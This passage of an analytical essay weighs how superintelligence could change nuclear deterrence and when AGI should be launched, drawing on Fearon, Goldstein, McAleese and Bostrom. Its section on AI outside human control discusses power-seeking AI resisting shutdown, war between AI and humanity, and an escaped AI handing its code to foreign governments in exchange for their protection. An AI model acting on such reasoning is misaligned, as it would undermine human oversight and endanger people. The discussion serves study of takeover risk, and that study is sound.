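How much one power's dominance reduced the risk would depend heavily on how long it lasted. At 0.24 per cent a year, the experts' rate in the 2024 survey, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over a century is 21 per cent. If dominance cut the yearly risk to a tenth of that rate for 20 years and then ended, the chance over the century would still be 18 per cent. If it lasted all 100 years, the chance would be 2.4 per cent.

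### Several superintelligent powers

If several countries had superintelligence, each could still have much to lose from a war with the others. Fearon expects AGI to give states new ways to harm one another's people, but he thinks this would only add to the vulnerability that nuclear weapons already create. He also guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional war. An attacker has to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting would make that deadlier. If he is right, countries would have less reason to start invasions that could lead to nuclear war.

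The effect on deterrence also depends on how fast new weapons appear. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better training methods and better ways of using trained models have each added roughly another threefold, for a combined increase of more than thirtyfold a year. Once AI matches human research effort, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

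Some of this research would probably lead to new weapons of mass destruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention biological weapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner also expects new defences, including impenetrable missile shields, but he thinks they would repeatedly upset deterrence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States would have dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting to develop it. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

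If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people cannot think or learn ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. Suppose one invention every ten years makes a country's nuclear forces vulnerable, and the country needs two years to fix the problem. It is then vulnerable for a fifth of the time. If inventions came ten times as often and repairs were ten times as fast, that share would stay the same. But if inventions came ten times as often and repairs were only twice as fast, a new threat would appear every year and take a year to fix, so the country would always be vulnerable.

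Such repairs depend largely on physical work, like building submarines and training crews, which AI might not speed up as much as research. Attackers would face the same delays, because they would also have to build and test what they invented. The most worrying inventions are therefore those that need little construction, such as software for breaking into military networks or a germ that a small laboratory could make.

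MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help leaders keep up, but they expect human brains and slow institutions to remain bottlenecks. They also warn against leaving every problem to superintelligence, because some problems will arrive first and some solutions will work only if people start early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree to share power while none of them knows which will end up ahead.

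The number of powers also matters, because three powers form three pairs that could go to war, while nine form 36. Aschenbrenner worries that countries such as North Korea could steal superintelligence and use it to make weapons. US intelligence agencies believe that North Korea has a biological weapons programme but limited ability to genetically alter germs, and superintelligence could remove that limit.

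With several superintelligent powers, the yearly risk would fall only if each could survive a surprise attack, identify the attacker and repair its defences faster than new threats appeared. The risk might well rise during the burst of invention and fall later, once fewer surprises were left to discover. Even then, Rendall and colleagues consider it almost certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. At a constant risk of 0.24 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 years is 91 per cent. At a tenth of that rate, it is still 21 per cent.

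A more lasting peace would probably require the powers to give up some of their independence. Bostrom thinks a singleton could form without conquest if countries came to share basic values or adopted a moral code that rewarded those who followed it. Either arrangement could make peace last, but rivals would first have to trust each other enough to join.

### AI outside human control

The states that built superintelligence might lose control of it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such an AI might harm people without hating them, by using resources they needed. It might also resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goals afterwards.

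Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that earlier writers neglected the danger that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. People could have the same fear of the AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between AI and humanity. He considers AI that has goals at odds with ours, can plan strategically and is about as powerful as humanity. Many copies of one system could act together, or a large corporation run by AI could gather enough resources to rival a state, so the AI would not need a government of its own.

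Goldstein thinks AI and people would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war, which can rule out any deal. Tests of AI give scores on particular tasks, and nobody knows how to turn those scores into a chance of winning a war. There would also be no earlier war between them to learn from. Many people might refuse to bargain with AI because they assume it could never be more than an obedient tool.

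The commitment problem would be harder still, because the AI would probably keep getting stronger. Fearon's work suggests that rational rivals can often adjust a deal when power shifts gradually, but AI's abilities sometimes jump suddenly. Some compromises would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would give people power over the AI, while an AI that people allowed to improve itself could soon demand better terms.

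Once fighting began, the two sides might also struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 40 to each side and a total war is worth 10. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 30. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In human wars, recognisable limits such as coastlines, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, help each side expect the other to hold back.

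Many of these limits would do little to restrain an AI. It might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Germs and poison gas would not harm it, so people could not deter a biological attack by threatening to respond in kind. They could threaten its computers and power supply, but that threat would be weak if the AI had copies in many countries.

Goldstein's remedies include better tests, limits on how fast AI improves, and trade that would give both sides more to lose from war. He also suggests giving AI a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war might stay at its borders. He adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists" for attacks. People would announce which group of computers they would destroy in return for each city attacked. These measures might make war less likely, but some would also give an untrustworthy AI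 more resources.

The model no longer applies if AI becomes far stronger than people. Goldstein leaves that case out because such an AI would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. It might defeat people quickly, without a war. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues, more hopefully, that a greedy superintelligence with no rivals would still have a reason to spare people, because it could keep taking a share of what they produced. The paper adds that if there were several superintelligences, people could flee from the worst of them. Both arguments depend on people producing something worth taking, which may not be true once machines can do all the work more cheaply.

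An escaped AI could also make war between states more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that the AI might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them achieve world domination. Countries trying to stop it would then also have to deal with governments protecting it.

If AI were about as powerful as humanity, the yearly risk of war between them would be low only if both sides roughly agreed on how strong each was and the AI improved slowly enough for them to keep adjusting their deal. That peace might end once the AI could win with few losses. A far stronger AI could end wars between states for good by taking away their weapons. Whether people were any safer would then depend on the AI's goals, which they could no longer change.

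### How much can anyone predict?

The political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues quote this line and conclude that superintelligence's effects on international relations are very hard to predict. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

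Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a country isolates its nuclear command from outside networks, someone can always reply that AGI will brainwash the people who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

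He also gives examples of what superintelligence could not do. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose a route of attack, no amount of intelligence could reveal the choice before the order went out. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagreed with one another.

Fearon also points out that if people believe in AI with unlimited powers, their only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan depends on a power that is almost unstoppable but uses its strength with restraint.

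Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have struggled to imagine viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The limits Fearon describes are most convincing against the claim that AI could guarantee one difficult result, such as destroying every submarine in a single attack. They are less reassuring about an AI that could try many ways of gaining power and needed only one to work. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself.

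## Is the existing danger a reason to build AGI sooner?

The danger of nuclear war is a reason to build AGI eventually, if AGI would reduce that danger, but only a weak reason to hurry. Each year of delay leaves the world exposed to nuclear war for another year, but it also gives researchers another year to make AGI safer. On most plausible figures, the first years of delay reduce the risk from AGI by more than they add to the risk from nuclear war. The case for speed is much stronger for someone who cares only about people now alive, but mainly because AGI might save them from old age and disease.

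### Macías's "exit strategy"

Arturo Macías (2023) argues for building AGI sooner in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Macías sees two ways out of the nuclear danger. One is a gradual process in which countries gain less from conquest, as wealth comes to depend on education and technology instead of land, and trade brings their elites closer together. He watched this happen for about 25 years, until Xi Jinping concentrated power in his own hands, Russia invaded Ukraine and North Korea expanded its arsenal. Macías concludes that human institutions make too many mistakes for a world with nuclear weapons.

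The other way to escape the danger is through technology. Macías hopes that AGI would find better political solutions than people can, and that people would trust it because it would have no group interests of its own. He concludes that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

He is right that a constant yearly risk makes war almost certain eventually, but a short delay adds little risk. The experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 0.24 per cent a year, or about 2.4 per cent over ten years. His political hope is also doubtful, because it requires nuclear powers to take advice from an AI that a rival might have built.

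Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, similarly said in 2025 that he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming (TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). His examples were climate change and disease, not war.

In the comments on Macías's post, Jackson Wagner accepted that the chance of full-scale nuclear war might be 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year. Even at the higher rate, the chance over 30 years is only about 14 per cent. He thought an AI catastrophe in that time might be more likely than nuclear war, and would be more likely to kill everyone. Wagner would accept another decade of nuclear risk if it allowed a decade of research on alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers or users intend).

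Macías replied that the survivors of a nuclear war might live under military rulers who cared only about nuclear supremacy. He also imagined a civilisation that never recovers, because recovery from a nuclear war takes 1,000 years and a new one happens every 150 years.

Macías thinks the lack of any sign of aliens suggests that nuclear war destroys more civilisations than AI does, because an AI that wiped out its makers would still spread through space. Wagner answered that if such an AI spread at close to the speed of light, we wouldn't see it before it reached us. The lack of signs is therefore poor evidence about which danger is greater.

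### McAleese's comparison

Wagner's trade-off is between two kinds of risk. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe while the world stays as it is. Transition risk is the one-off chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Waiting adds years of background risk but may reduce transition risk.

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk of nuclear war during a delay with the risk of building superintelligence sooner, using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 per cent a year. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage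 point. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about 1,000 times as much risk as nuclear war adds in that year.

The ratio is so large partly because Ord counts only nuclear wars from which humanity would never recover, while the 2024 survey counted any that killed more than 10 million people. Using the experts' estimate of 0.24 per cent instead, a year's delay would still remove about four times as much risk as it added.

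McAleese's estimate of one point a year is the weakest number in the comparison. He expects the easiest safety problems to be solved first, which would slow progress, but thinks that more researchers and more relevant experiments would make up for it. If they didn't, the case for waiting would weaken over time.

McAleese thinks the best argument for building AGI sooner is the danger from other new technologies, especially synthetic biology, which could let many more people cause a catastrophe. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, more than 30 times his figure for nuclear war. An aligned superintelligence might help people survive these technologies, but AI could also make them arrive sooner. McAleese would rather delay the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which would leave more time to work on alignment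 without adding as much risk from other sources.

### The best time to launch

A simple model shows how long a delay would be worthwhile. It treats AGI and the superintelligence that follows as a single launch. Let *h* be the yearly background risk, and let *p*(*t*) be the transition risk if developers launch after *t* years. Assume for now that a successful launch ends the background risk for good. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is then

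*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The first factor is the chance of reaching the launch without a war, which falls as time passes. The second is the chance that the launch goes well, which rises if research makes AGI safer. The logarithm of *S* is −*ht* + ln(1 − *p*(*t*)). Setting its derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

*h* = −*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)).

The left side is the harm from waiting slightly longer, and the right side is the proportional gain in the chance of a successful launch. The formula divides by 1 − *p* because a war before the launch makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. If AGI had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, half the futures lost to war would have been lost even without the war.

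Suppose the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls continuously at 10 per cent a year, so that *p*(*t*) = 0.2e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>. The rule becomes *h* = 0.1*p*/(1 − *p*), which means launching once *p* has fallen to *h*/(*h* + 0.1).

| Yearly background risk | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Chance of avoiding both catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters in 2024) | 37 years | 0.5% | 97.7% |
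| 0.24% (experts in 2024) | 21 years | 2.3% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |

Launching immediately would give an 80 per cent chance in every row. It would be the best choice only if the background risk were above 2.5 per cent a year, about ten times the experts' rate. Even at Macías's hypothetical rate of one war every 150 years, or about 0.67 per cent a year, waiting almost 12 years would be justified.

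The exact dates matter less than they seem to. At the experts' rate, launching after either 10 or 40 years would give a chance of about 90 per cent. A one-year pause would raise the chance from 80 to 81.7 per cent, so a short delay is worthwhile even if a long one is impossible.

The 20 per cent starting point is only an illustration. McAleese cites two surveys in which AI experts gave typical answers of 18 and 5 per cent. If the starting point were 5 per cent, the best delay at the experts' rate would be less than 8 years.

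An earlier model by Binder (2021) gives the same rule. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. Binder writes the rule in terms of the chance that AGI is aligned, which is 1 − *p* here, so the two equations are identical. In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1 per cent and the transition risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Under the formula above, launch should come when the transition risk falls to about 1 per cent.

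Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thought it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war that most of humanity would survive, it would launch AGI at a transition risk of 9 per cent. Launching then might be reasonable for the government but far too early for everyone else.

### Does waiting make AGI safer?

The case for delay depends on the transition risk falling. If it stayed at 20 per cent however long people waited, any background risk would be a reason to launch at once. If it fell by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay at the experts' rate would be about 3 years. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is finished sooner. If the transition risk fell by 50 per cent a year, the best delay would be between 7 and 8 years. The longest delays make sense when progress is steady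 but not quick.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. For example, a stage with a yearly risk of 0.24 per cent carries an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe if it lasts 50 years, but 6 per cent if it lasts 25.

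They allow for exceptions, including cases where acceleration adds to the danger, and AGI may well be one. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that bringing risky experiments forward does not in itself change the total transition risk. But doing them faster can raise it. If doubling the pace made each year four times as dangerous, the total risk would roughly double even though the experiments took half as long.

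*Existential Risk and Growth* mainly argues against the idea that stopping progress would be safe. According to its newer abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution in 2025, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero, and may be high, if a risky technology already exists. That is a good argument against banning AGI forever, but it doesn't rule out a delay that researchers use to make AGI safer.

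*Book Review*, a reply to the growth argument, considers a case in which growth raises the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent for 20 years and then cuts it to 0.05 per cent. In that case, growth would take 100 years to break even on the risk of nuclear war. The reply accepts this reasoning for steady risks such as nuclear war but finds it less convincing for transition risks.

### How much of the danger would AGI remove?

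The model has so far assumed that a successful launch ends the background risk completely. Suppose it removes only a share *r*. The yearly risk after the launch is then (1 − *r*)*h*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe until some later date *T* is

e<sup>−*ht*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*t*)) × e<sup>−(1 − *r*)*h*(*T* − *t*)</sup>.

The launch date affects only the factor e<sup>−*rht*</sup>(1 − *p*(*t*)), so the same rule applies with *rh* in place of *h*. At the experts' rate, the best delay rises from 21 years to 28 years if AGI removes half the danger and to 44 years if it removes a tenth.

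If AGI left the danger unchanged, *r* would be zero and waiting would do no harm in this model. If AGI made war more likely, *r* would be negative and each year of delay would reduce both risks, so the existing danger would be no reason to hurry. A single dominant power might make *r* positive, while several superintelligent rivals could make it negative, at least while new weapons were being developed quickly.

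The model also treats a nuclear war as equally bad as an AI catastrophe, which favours building AGI sooner. A war that killed 10 million people would kill about one person in 800, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. If each nuclear war destroyed a tenth as much of humanity's future as an AI catastrophe would, *h* should count for a tenth as much, and the best delay would again be 44 years. With Ord's figure of 0.001 per cent, which covers only wars that humanity would never recover from, the best delay would be 76 years.

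Macías's reply to Wagner matters here because deaths may be a poor measure of how bad a war would be. If the survivors built AGI recklessly, a war could ruin the future without killing everyone. But even if a war halved humanity's chance of a good future, the best delay at the experts' rate would be 28 years.

### Races and pauses

The background risk may also depend on how people build AGI, so a country that raced to build it to escape nuclear war could make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that hastening AI development adds to nuclear instability. Suppose racing cut the time to launch from 21 years to 10, but raised the yearly risk of war from 0.24 to 1 per cent until then. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes would fall from 93 to 84 per cent.

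Waiting could be dangerous too. Bostrom thinks the world may become less safe around the time AGI becomes possible, because AI just short of it could spread biological weapons, control huge swarms of drones or raise the stakes enough to cause a major war. If this pushed the yearly risk to 1 per cent for the whole wait, the best delay would shrink to 8 years. But this is a reason to launch AGI sooner only if doing so would end these dangers, and AGI might instead make the same weapons even easier to build.

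A badly designed pause could increase the risk of war in other ways. Bostrom warns that a ban with an exception for national security would move AI work from companies to armed forces. Under an international ban, some countries might secretly cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. In the example above, a pause is worth starting unless it raises the yearly risk above 2.5 per cent. This limit falls as AGI becomes safer, reaching 1.1 per cent when the transition risk is 10 per cent. So even if a tense pause is worth starting, it may not be worth continuing for decades.

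It is also unclear who could impose a 21-year delay. A leading company could use its lead for extra safety work, but Bostrom notes that such leads last only a few months. He suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. A much longer pause would need strict worldwide enforcement, which he fears could become permanent or help create a totalitarian world government.

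### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 more years to live, but would have about 1,400 if everyone's yearly risk of dying fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching now would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, since 0.03 × 1,400 is about 40.

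Bostrom then considers delaying AGI while it becomes safer. If the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months. The model above gave 21 years for almost the same figures. The results differ because the models include different yearly risks. Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, at 2.5 per cent a year, which is about ten times the experts' rate for nuclear catastrophe. Adding that nuclear risk to his model, and assuming that every such war killed everyone, would eliminate the delay, a change of only 8 months. His results therefore depend mainly on ageing and disease, and very little on the danger of war.

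The best launch date also depends on how people value extra life. If they care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the best delay rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. The best date is generally earlier for old and sick people than for young and healthy people.

Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to be most productive in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. This is a good reason to save a short pause for that period. But a government that suspects a rival has just built AGI might be most tempted to attack during the same period.

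In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly that Bostrom's way of deciding leaves out future generations and pays too little attention to what living people want. Many people would refuse to accept even a small chance of human extinction in return for a life of 1,000 years. If future people count as much as present ones, deaths from old age are a much weaker reason to hurry, because each generation is followed by another unless humanity goes extinct.

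A critic in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not think only existing people matter. He had planned a second analysis based on existential risk but set it aside, and he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

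Häggström also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom expects the decision to come from a process that falls well short of that and thinks the more useful question is how people can influence it.
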